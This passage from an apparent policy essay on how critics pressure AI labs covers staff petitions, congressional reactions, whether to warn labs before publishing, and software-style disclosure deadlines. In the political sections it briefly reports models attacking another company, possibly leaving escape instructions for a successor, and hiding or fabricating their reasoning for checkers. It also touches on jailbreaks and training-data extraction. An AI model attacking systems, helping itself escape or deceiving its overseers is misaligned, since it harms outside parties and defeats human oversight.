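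The other groups' caution was defensible. An official who has never heard of a danger may dismiss everything a stranger says once he tells her it could kill everyone, and some useful measures don't depend on her believing it. She may also refuse a second meeting to a group she regards as campaigners. But a recommendation made without its real justification is easy to drop later, because nobody in the ministry can explain why it was there.

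Most outside organisations are presumably silent for the simpler reason that their main concerns are other issues, such as bias, jobs or child safety, and an official who concluded this would be right. The founder's team searched 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. About 7 percent raised some concern about losing control of AI, but only around ten described the danger as extinction, humanity losing power or superintelligence beyond control. The search matched exact phrases, so it probably missed a few.

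Some groups are silent because nobody has invited them to speak. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Officials with this schedule hear mainly from companies, even if independent experts would have told them something different.

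### How Washington responded when staff spoke

In July 2026 lab employees jointly petitioned the US government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for an international effort and warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, after which AI's capabilities could advance beyond what people can understand or control. Its more than 1,100 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman wrote that he signed because the petition helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

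The letter's wording made it easy to sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, pointed out that it asked governments to prepare a way to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It also did not say explicitly that the danger might include extinction. People could therefore sign while disagreeing about how urgent the danger was, and those who thought the 2023 pause letter premature had less reason to worry about raising a false alarm again. The letter drew more than twenty times the 50 signatures Nanda had thought possible, but he was guessing how many people would ask for a stop, so it doesn't prove him wrong.

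Signing also carried little risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already supported having the option to slow down. Both companies welcomed the letter, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), while Meta declined to comment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and he had also discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to staff who publicly asked for something their employer opposed. It did show legislators that many employees across the labs shared the same worries.

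Congress was already paying attention because of the attack on Hugging Face. By 10 August House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Legislators can ask a lab what it thinks instead of inferring it from silence, although Democrats, then in the minority, could not compel an answer.

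Jacob Coxon's resignation in September caused a stronger reaction. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, credited his posts with setting off a frenzy in which dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI. California Democrat Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" so that a person could stop an AI system. Arizona Democratic senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee.

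This reaction is hard to explain if legislators had already assumed that lab staff were frightened. Hinton and the labs' own chief executives had been talking about extinction for years, and far more people had signed the July letter. Coxon's posts were blunter, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up, and he had given up his equity in the company to speak out. This fits Soares's view that policymakers learn something new from plain statements by insiders. But Coxon was speaking less than two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked another company, and the same posts might have gone unnoticed a year earlier.

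Some legislators still weren't persuaded. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who brought extreme predictions usually undermined their credibility. Cautious think tanks fear roughly this reaction. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would spare their staff from learning the subject in depth.

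The Republican leadership showed little sign of urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the election, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. According to NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. That September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology chief executives that relied largely on internal and external auditors. Two of the signatories, Altman and Amodei, had said that AI development needed to slow down. Trump had heard the warning and rejected it, so more outspoken staff would probably have made little difference to him.

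#### Anonymous warnings and the new Congress

In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills.

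Three weeks after the election, Mills's sources gave legislators the most detailed account yet of opinion inside the labs. Some thought the problems with the unreleased models could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. Researchers said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a harmless version of it for the people checking them.

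Readers could not tell who these people were, how senior they were, or how many of their colleagues disagreed. Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

Congress did put it off. By early December, AP reported, members had drafted several bills, some of them bipartisan, but had not agreed on the main ideas or on whether federal law should override state laws. The proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models, and mandatory incident reporting. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the select committee to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In a September AP-NORC poll,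 64 percent of Americans had said AI was developing too fast.

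## Should a critic tell the lab before publishing?

A critic who has decided to go public can still contact the lab first. People often call this giving notice, but they use the phrase for several arrangements that give the lab very different amounts of power. Most of the debate about notice comes from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many AI safety researchers post. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, mostly had small charities in mind when they discussed notice.

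### Five kinds of contact

| What the critic does | What the lab gains | What the critic gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Heads-up: she tells the lab that criticism is coming, and when | Time to prepare | Surprise |
| Request for comment: she puts specific claims or questions to the lab | Knowledge of the main allegations | Some of what she knows, and perhaps a clue to who told her |
| Sharing the draft | The whole argument, with its wording and evidence | The chance to publish before the lab has a point-by-point rebuttal |
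| Embargo: one or both sides agree to publish nothing before a set time | Certainty about the date, if the critic is bound | Freedom to publish early if something changes |
| Letting the lab edit | Control over the text | Her independence |

An embargo usually binds whoever receives the material. A critic might send her draft on condition that the lab keeps quiet about it until a set date, which protects her only if the lab keeps its word. A lab might also offer her an unreleased document if she holds her article until the launch, which lets the lab choose when the criticism appears.

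Letting the subject edit goes much further than accepting corrections, because a critic who corrects a mistake the lab has pointed out still decides what to publish. It can lead to the subject deciding whether anything is published at all. Bockman explained in *Our Thinking on Only Publishing Approved Reviews* that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, did not publish information about organisations without their consent. The group's *Charity Evaluation Handbook* (2025) still includes a stage called "review approval". The policy may persuade more charities to take part, but readers who find no review of a charity can't tell whether it did badly, refused permission or never applied.

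### Why critics might give notice

The best-known argument for giving notice is Jeff Kaufman's essay *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023). Kaufman, a long-standing member of the effective altruism community, asked people who criticise the community's organisations to send them a draft about a week before publishing, unless the matter is very urgent. He argued that outsiders often lack important details, and that the staff of an organisation taken by surprise must either drop everything to answer at once or answer late, when many readers have already lowered their opinion of it and moved on.

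When a lab corrects a mistaken criticism days after publication, some people who read the criticism never see the correction. Suppose 1,000 people read the criticism and 1,000 read the correction three days later, but only 600 read both. The other 400 who read the criticism still believe the mistake. If the lab's reply appears beneath the criticism from the start, nearly all of the criticism's readers have a chance to see the reply.

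Kaufman thought a forum post about Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, would have benefited from advance notice. The post asked why the charity's climate fund gave $1.6 million to a consulting firm. Kaufman thought it read like an exposé of corruption, and that Founders Pledge was right to reply quickly before people drew the wrong conclusion. Another reader saw only a mild complaint about thin grant reports. Kaufman contrasted this post with a critique of the Happier Lives Institute's estimate of how much therapy helps a patient's family. That critic had shared a draft, so the institute published a detailed response at the same time as the critique.

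Supporters of advance notice also think it makes criticism less stressful for its recipients, who may then take the next criticism more seriously. The critic may discover that her main claim is wrong and avoid some embarrassment. Kaufman did not think the critic owed the organisation any changes, or even a conversation. A critic can tell the organisation that she will publish the draft as it stands and discuss objections in the comments.

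### Objections to expecting it

A day after the essay appeared, it had a net score of 171 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum and 19 on LessWrong, where it had received far more comments.

Kaufman conceded that some good posts would never be published if critics had to wait. Some people write only because they can publish immediately, and he had written his own essay in one sitting. Nobody can count the abandoned posts, so a community that expects critics to notify labs first will see the errors this prevents more easily than the criticism it loses.

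If critics are expected to give notice, those with the most serious complaints may be the most likely to stay silent. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of former employees of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder went to prison for fraud. They would have had good reason to fear warning their old managers, and many would have preferred to say nothing. They may also have been afraid to admit their fear. Kaufman then added an exception for critics who expect retaliation or want no further contact with the organisation. The exception is sensible, but critics who use it must either explain their fear or leave readers wondering why they gave no notice.

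Expecting critics to give notice also tends to favour the powerful. A volunteer has less time for correspondence than an organisation with staff, and readers may excuse a missing notice when they already dislike the target. One forum user compared the expectation to a regressive tax. Others expected debates about a critic's manners to crowd out debates about her claims, because the target's friends can always say she should have waited longer.

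Sarah Levin, another commenter, thought critics should give advance warning only to organisations that have shown they respond well. She would warn GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has paid large cash prizes to its critics, but not the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had once broken a critic's request for confidentiality and used the draft to prepare a hostile reply. Another forum user thought that breach was an honest mistake by busy people, but even an accidental breach can harm a critic who needs confidentiality.

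The blogger dynomight, in *Arguing without warning*, went further and suggested that critics should sometimes publish without notice, even when criticizing friends, to establish that nobody is entitled to it. On this view, careful criticism is already scarce, and private clarification helps only the two people involved. Other readers lose if the critic raises her concern privately and then drops it. Some would never have thought of the objection but would have found the author's answer unconvincing. Others had the same objection and would have accepted the answer, but would never have written to ask.

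This is a good argument against settling disputes in private, but a weak one against giving the lab notice. A critic can send the lab her draft, decline to discuss it, and publish on the date she gave, so the whole exchange still happens in public. dynomight was also writing mainly about published arguments, which readers can judge for themselves, unlike claims about what happened inside an organisation.

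#### Evidence that might disappear

VettedCauses, a small group that reviews charities, had published two critical reviews without contacting their subjects. In *Request for Guidance* (2025), it feared that a charity with advance warning might alter the web pages a review relied on, or fix its mistakes in the last few days before publication and then dismiss the review as out of date.

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, replied that critics can save copies of the pages with an independent web archive before they write to the charity. A charity that then secretly changed a page would look worse. However, another commenter found that these archives often miss videos and may capture only one tab of a spreadsheet. Nanda thought that if a charity quietly fixed a mistake, readers would still see that it had made the mistake and that the critic had prompted the correction. The critic can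 make sure of this by stating in the article when she contacted the charity and what it changed afterwards.

### What the Effective Altruism Forum decided

In spring 2025 the forum's moderators encouraged critics to contact the people they were criticising and give them a chance to reply alongside the post. The moderators don't ban anyone or remove posts for ignoring this recommendation. They were most concerned about criticism that could damage someone's reputation if people read it without a response. If contacting the target would stop a critic from posting, she can ask the moderators to do it and collect the response.

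Jason, a lawyer who posts under his first name, pointed out that readers can still penalise a critic who gives no notice, by downvoting the post or declining to discuss it until the organisation has had time to answer. He guessed that the median forum user's view of advance notice would fall about 70 percent of the way from "seen as optional" to "done in almost all cases", and set up a vote to find out.

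*Poll* (2025) defined meaningful notice as enough time for the organisation to have a reasonable chance of replying when the criticism appears. The critic did not have to give the organisation as much time as it wanted, or change anything. The definition left out responses to an organisation's own recent statements, on the grounds that these continue a conversation the organisation started. A second question asked how much notice to give an organisation with about seven staff, on a scale with roughly a week in the middle.

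One voter moved from 20 percent to 80 percent after reading the definition properly, with exceptions for protecting a source and for real safety issues. Several others said their answer depended on the case. One commenter wanted critics to give three weeks' notice because staff take holidays, while another thought anything over two weeks was onerous. A voter who wanted as few obstacles to criticism as possible suggested changing how the forum displays replies instead of asking critics to wait. Jason wanted a fairly clear minimum, so that a critic who met it would not have to defend her conduct afterwards. Whatever the exact split, the voters were people who chose to take part on one community's forum, and they were thinking about organisations much smaller than OpenAI.

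### When the target is a lab

Kaufman meant his advice for criticism within the effective altruism community, and did not think a newspaper reporting on one of its organisations should have to meet the same standard. Jason said he would not have expected critics to notify some Anthropic employees before criticising their public remarks, partly because the employees were speaking for a company worth billions of dollars and would never have come to the forum to defend themselves. However, lab employees do sometimes reply on such forums. In *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, a thread on LessWrong, someone speaking for Anthropic answered criticism of its governance and asked readers to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers".

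The fairness argument for advance notice is much weaker for a lab than for a small charity. Aidan Alexander, who worked at a charity with two staff, recalled that a critic's warning had gone to his spam folder while his only colleague was on leave. OpenAI has press officers who answer newspapers every day. A lab may still need time to write a detailed technical reply, because engineers have to find the facts and lawyers have to approve the wording, but it can easily publish a short statement within hours.

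Accuracy is a stronger reason to contact the lab first, because so much of a lab's work is not public. A request for comment can also bring out new information. For example, Google named the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro after TIME asked about the parliamentarians' letter.

Notifying a lab before publication is also riskier for some critics than for others. A company with a large legal budget can threaten to sue, and if the critic has signed a confidentiality agreement, it can ask a court to stop publication. An outsider who relies on public documents has little to fear from an injunction, but a current employee could lose her job before the article appears. The lab may also use the time to publish its own version first. Or it may fix the problem, which is often what the critic wanted, as when Meta restricted its chatbots after The Wall Street Journal shared its findings.

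### How journalists give a right of reply

News organisations have long had to balance the same considerations. A right of reply is a chance for the criticised party to answer before or alongside publication. Under rule 7.11 of the Broadcasting Code from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, people facing significant allegations in a programme should normally get "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". The Editors' Code, which most British newspapers follow, is less demanding. It entitles people to a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies when reasonably called for, and a newspaper can provide that after publication.

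In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights refused to make advance notice a legal duty. Max Mosley, a former head of world motor racing's governing body, had argued that the News of the World should have been required to warn him before exposing his private life, so that he could ask a court to intervene. The judges worried that a general duty would also discourage serious reporting.

Reporters usually send the subject a request for comment but not the draft. The subject learns the allegations and the deadline, but not the story's structure, the full evidence or the sources' identities. This is a better model for criticism of a lab than Kaufman's shared draft, which assumes that both sides want the same thing. Levin objected to that assumption even for charities, and it is less likely to hold when a critic is trying to delay a profitable product.

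### When to give notice

A critic should tell the lab before publishing a damaging factual claim that only the lab can check. Jason gives the example of a charity that claims to have served 10,000 meals. A reviewer can use public documents to show that the charity has not proved its claim, but needs more evidence, and normally the charity's answer, to say that it never served the meals. By the same standard, critics needed to ask xAI before claiming that it had run no safety tests on Grok 4. Critics should also give notice before publishing accusations against a named employee.

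A critic doesn't have to notify the lab before commenting on its public statements, such as a system card, a safety framework or a chief executive's speech. The lab chose the words and should be ready to defend them, and readers can check the criticism against the text. Giving notice can also delay a response to a launch, and fewer people will care about one that appears eight days later. She may still want to check a technical point with the lab if she isn't sure she has understood it.

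Telling the lab first is unwise when it could expose a source. Even a question can identify someone if only four people had seen the document it is based on. A draft can also reveal more than intended. When the charity reviewers shared some emails in 2025, they covered names with black bars, but the text remained underneath and Kaufman's software read it. If the emails had come from inside a lab, that mistake could have ended someone's career. Exporting an edited screenshot as a flat image avoids the problem. If the claim matters and the source is at risk, a newspaper or a lawyer may be able to question the lab without revealing how the information got out.

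A critic should also hold off on telling the lab if she expects it to destroy evidence. She can usually save public material before writing to the lab. This includes a model's answers, which are worth saving because a lab can block a prompt within days, as Microsoft did. She can't save a lab's internal logs, so she may do better to take the matter to someone with the power to demand them.

Urgent danger is a reason not to wait, but not always a reason to publish without telling the lab. If people could use the information to protect themselves, for example by no longer giving an AI agent their passwords, the critic can publish and tell the lab at the same time. If publication would mainly help attackers, she should tell the lab immediately. Computer-security researchers then allow a fixed period for repairs before publishing.

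### What a good notice contains

Later in 2025 the charity reviewers tried giving notice and did it badly, as VettedCauses described in a second request for guidance. On 26 March they promised Sinergia, an animal charity, at least 24 hours to read their next article before publication, but gave no publication date. Sinergia asked to see the draft and then say how long it needed. The reviewers did not realise this was a request about the deadline. On 4 April they announced that they would publish on the 10th, and on the morning of the 9th they sent a draft without most of its citations. Sinergia complained, and they postponed publication.

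Kaufman went through the emails at their request. He thought a week would have been a reasonable default, and that they should have said at the start whether they were willing to revise the article. Without citations, Sinergia could not easily check whether they had quoted it out of context. His comments, adapted to a lab, suggest that a notice should include:

- **The claims.** The critic lists every damaging factual claim precisely enough for the lab to confirm or deny it. "Concerns about your testing" is too vague to answer.
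- **The evidence.** She cites the public documents she relies on, and leaves out anything that could identify a source.
- **The dates.** She gives one deadline for corrections and a later one for publication, with the time zone.
- **What she will not negotiate.** This normally includes her conclusions, her sources and the lab's wish to approve the text. She also says whether she will take calls, and whether she may quote the reply.

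A notice can be short:

> On Thursday 14 January I will publish an article saying that you released your latest model before finishing the biological-risk tests your safety framework requires. My claim is based on section 3 of the framework and the test dates in the system card. If this is wrong, please send me the correct dates by noon UTC on Tuesday 12 January. I will correct factual errors and link to any statement you publish. I will not share the draft, discuss sources or change my conclusion in exchange for access. Please reply in writing. I may quote you.

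A critic should send her criticism to the lab's press office and to someone responsible for the subject, and ask them to confirm that it arrived. If the lab asks for more time and says what it needs to check, one extension to a definite date is reasonable. Kaufman thought a critic could refuse further extensions. If nobody replies, she can publish on the date she gave and tell readers when she wrote and to whom.

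## Do publication deadlines make private reports work?

A critic about to publish an article on a missing safety report usually gives the lab a few days to respond. Computer-security researchers often give a company three months, because it needs time to fix the flaw and criminals could use the details before then. They tell the company at the start that they will publish when the time is up. Researchers and software companies have argued about these deadlines for decades, and there is far more evidence about them than about private feedback to AI labs.

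### Three ways to report a software flaw

The simplest way to report a flaw privately is to tell the vendor, the company or volunteer project that makes the software, and wait for it to release a repair, or patch. The vendor then decides when the public learns about the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies', says its researchers worked this way for more than a decade before they adopted deadlines (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many patches took over six months to arrive, and some never did. A vendor that believes nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry.

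Some researchers, frustrated with such delays, published everything immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Security researchers call this full disclosure. It warns users, who can at least stop using the software, and it embarrasses the vendor. But attackers also learn about the flaw while users have no patch to install.

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately and publishes it after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to vendors, adopted a period of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero chose 90 days when Google set it up in 2014. Project Zero, however, uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the older arrangement in which the vendor sets the date.

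Coordinated disclosure became more common because it gave each side part of what it wanted. Vendors got time to prepare a patch, and the people who found the flaws got a publication date that vendors could not keep postponing.

### What a deadline changes for the vendor

Suppose that repairing a flaw would cost a vendor $50,000 in engineers' time, and the vendor thinks that leaving it alone for a year carries a 2 percent chance of an attack that would cost it $1 million. The expected cost of waiting is $20,000, so a vendor that counts only its own money will wait, even if an attack would cost its customers much more. Now suppose whoever found the flaw promises to publish in 90 days, and the vendor expects the embarrassment of leaving it unrepaired to cost another $100,000. The expected cost of waiting rises to $120,000, so the vendor makes the repair.

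The vendor has to believe that the finder will publish at the deadline. If it thinks there is only a one in five chance of that, its expected cost of waiting is $40,000 and it still won't act. Project Zero has therefore tried to apply its rule consistently. By July 2025 it had extended the deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. The best known were Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, for which it allowed 216 days.

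Vendors also can't avoid the deadline by denying that there is a problem. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's response. The team believes vendors now examine its reports more carefully as a result.

### How much faster vendors patch

The best-known academic study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security information service, to measure how quickly vendors released patches and how publication affected their speed. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

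Comparing patch times for public and private flaws can mislead, because the choice of which flaws to publish wasn't random. In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on his blog The Shape of Code, Derek Jones reanalysed the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. Jones suggested that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first.

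After allowing for severity, year and type of vendor, Jones concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35 percent longer to patch. He seems to have read his result backwards, because in the kind of statistical model he used, a positive figure for private reports means that patches arrive sooner. His model also fitted the data poorly, so his estimate adds little to the original study.

According to Project Zero, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 percent) within 90 days between February 2015 and July 2025. They fixed another 238 within a 14-day grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that Project Zero added the grace period after angering vendors by publishing unfixed Apple and Microsoft flaws. In one case, the vendor's regular monthly update was due two days after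 the deadline.

These figures are impressive compared with the six-month waits the team had experienced earlier, but they come from Project Zero and include no comparison group. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons during those years, and a report from Google's specialists gets more attention than one from a stranger. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so part of its success may have meant slower fixes for flaws that other people reported more quietly.

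### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

In November 2026 Project Zero tightened its disclosure rule by ending the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a patch. Under the new rule, announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), the team publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already using.

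The reason is AI, which helps attackers find flaws quickly, so somebody else is more likely to discover the same flaw during the waiting period. Attackers can also use it to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which makes the extra month of secrecy pointless. Google's bug bounty programme offers some support for the first claim. *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, although careless AI-assisted reports may account for some of the increase.

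Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared having to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones, and warned that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich gave these concerns as reasons for shortening the deadline gradually.

Anthropic's models have found thousands of flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its publication deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. In the same post, the company admitted that it had not yet published some serious flaws that were past its existing deadline, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. This may give maintainers reason to doubt that Anthropic will enforce the shorter deadlines.

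#### When nobody has time to fix the flaw

Deadlines help less when a vendor is short of people. Over about nine weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reported that the security firm Tuskira found maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours. But only about 6 percent of the flaws had a visible patch when Tuskira checked. Some maintainers release patches without announcing them, so the share actually patched was probably higher.

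The backlog then grew. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a count by VulnCheck, another security firm. Maintainers had publicly fixed 217 of the flaws Anthropic had reported and had not publicly fixed 4,866. Anthropic had added many of the unfixed flaws to its public list since September, so their 90-day deadlines may not have passed. Some of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

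Project Zero has had a different experience. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicting that maintainers would burn out and give up. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. Project Zero sends far fewer reports than Anthropic and takes pride in their quality, which probably explains much of the difference. An AI lab can afford more engineers than a volunteer project, but critics who attached deadlines to dozens of trivial complaints would still give it a reason to ignore them all.

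### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have applied the 90-day rule to an AI lab. In summer 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found they could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. They warned that OpenAI could block their method without fixing the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the text.

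Few researchers had such a clear procedure to follow. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argued that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lagged far behind software security. They made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reports and follow agreed rules while testing, so that labs can reproduce and sort what they receive.
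- Labs should run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, modelled on bug bounties, and protect researchers who take part in good faith.
- The industry should build shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

The third proposal addresses a problem that ordinary software also has. A phone maker may depend on a patch from its chip supplier, and Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described how long such patches can take to reach users. With a jailbreak, though, other AI companies may not know they share the flaw, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI before publishing may surprise Google and Anthropic.

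#### Legal protection for researchers

In 2024, Longpre and others asked for two kinds of "safe harbour" for people who test AI models. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers, for example under anti-hacking laws, if they follow its rules. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for doing this work. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon has to ask it to, which looks like criminal activity to the lab's monitors.

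Several leading labs already offered some legal protection to people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but much less to researchers who tested whether a model gave dangerous or biased answers. Bug bounties had a similar gap. OpenAI's, which opened in April 2023, excluded the content of its models' answers. The company later paid for jailbreaks in special contests, including one in July 2025 for getting past ChatGPT Agent's biological-weapons safeguards, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their findings.

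A safe harbour protects a researcher only while she follows the company's rules, and those rules often cover publication. OpenAI's 2023 policy asked researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Unlike Project Zero's rule, this left the decision to OpenAI. If OpenAI missed its target, the researcher could keep waiting or publish without permission and perhaps lose her protection.

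#### Different rules for their own flaws

Google allows people who report flaws in its products to publish them, and asks for reasonable advance notice. It also automatically publishes reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn a reward of at least $10,000, waiting at least 30 days after it fixes the flaw. Finders can remain anonymous. Outsiders will learn much more about the flaws Google has fixed, but the rule does not cover those it never fixes.

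Anthropic's new deadlines have a similar limit. They apply to flaws the company finds in other people's software but not generally to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic's argument that old waiting periods are too long presumably applies to its own products too. Outsiders who find a flaw can announce a publication date in their first message, as Project Zero does. The security researchers whose bug reports OpenAI at first disregarded might have got an answer sooner this way, though they would have lost their payment under some bounty rules.

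### Which concerns about labs suit a deadline

A software flaw has an owner who can fix it, and the finder can usually rerun her test to check the fix. A jailbreak fix is harder to check, because the lab may block one version while others keep working. A careless safety culture has no definite flaw to fix. If a manager replies just before a 90-day deadline that the company takes safety seriously, a critic will struggle to show that nothing has changed.

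Even Project Zero has found it hard to decide whether a vendor has fixed something, especially when the code runs on the vendor's own computers, as most labs' models do. Under its new rule, it publishes on the same day whether or not the vendor has fixed the problem, and it can describe what the vendor has done. A lab's critic can likewise publish on the date she gave, include the lab's account of its changes, and let readers judge them, which is easier than bargaining with the lab over whether it has done enough.

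The main reason for a long wait is that publication might help attackers, but news that a lab has broken a promise doesn't help anyone break into a computer. A critic who had privately given xAI 90 days to produce its missing system card for Grok 4 would have kept quiet until October 2025, seven weeks after xAI published the card under public pressure. Someone reporting a broken promise needs to give only the short notice that any critic might give before publishing a factual claim.

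Some criticism of a lab's conduct could help attackers, however. A detailed account of how OpenAI failed to monitor its tests, or of who could read its code, might have been useful to a spy. Critics can announce a problem without revealing the details, as Project Zero did in a trial that began in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it named the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gave no technical information. An evaluator could announce that she had reported a problem with a lab's internal security and would publish her conclusions on a certain date. This would create the public record that private feedback usually lacks.

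The announcement could also cause needless alarm. Willis defended the trial partly by arguing that everybody expects software to contain flaws. But few people would react calmly to a notice that an evaluator had found a serious but unspecified danger at OpenAI.

| Concern | How a critic can check for a change | Could the details help an attacker? | Suitable timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaw in a lab's product | Repeat the test | Yes | Publish after 30 to 90 days |
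| Jailbreak | Repeat the test and try variations | Yes | Publish a summary after a fixed period, without a usable method |
| Missing system card | Look for it | No | A few days' notice at most |
| Safety test that a lab promised and skipped | Ask for dates and results | Rarely | Set a date before the model's release if possible |
| Poor monitoring inside the lab | Only staff and evaluators can check | Sometimes | Short deadline, with sensitive details held back |
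| Careless safety culture | No clear test | No | No deadline, unless the critic can ask for something specific |
| Building more powerful models at all | Watch what the lab trains and releases | No | Argue in public |

Critics can sometimes make a vague concern specific enough for a deadline. For example, instead of saying that a lab rushes its safety work, they could say that its staff have no system that alerts them when a model under test reaches the internet. They could then give the lab until March to install one, and an evaluator with access could check whether it had.

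An evaluator inside a lab can lose her access if the lab ends the relationship, unlike security researchers at Project Zero, who can buy a phone and test it without asking the manufacturer. Her best chance of an effective deadline is to put it in the access agreement before she starts. The agreement could require the lab to finish its redactions within, say, 30 days, and let her publish the rest whether or not the lab has acted on her advice.

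An agreed publication date would still work only when the lab would rather make the change than face the embarrassment. Retesting a login page might take an engineer a few days. OpenAI's new monitoring is far more expensive, and delaying a flagship model could cost even more.

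## What do other industries show about private and public pressure?

Software companies often patch a flaw before the deadline because they would rather fix it than be embarrassed. Investors, human-rights groups and animal-welfare campaigners often ask for changes that cost more than a patch, and researchers have studied how their targets respond to private requests, public criticism and both together. None of these targets is much like an AI lab. There are only a few leading labs, the public can't easily boycott them, and each fears its rivals will overtake it if it slows down.

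### Investors who ask privately

*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money. Between 1999 and 2009 the manager contacted 613 American public companies about their environmental, social or governance practices (governance covers matters such as executive pay and the make-up of the board). It pursued 2,152 cases, each a series of letters, emails, calls or meetings about one issue. It recorded a success when the company made the change it had asked for.

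Companies agreed to what was asked in 18 percent of cases. Success took two or three contacts on average, and the median wait was a year. Companies agreed to 24 percent of governance requests but only 13 percent of environmental and social ones, which are closer to what critics ask of AI labs.

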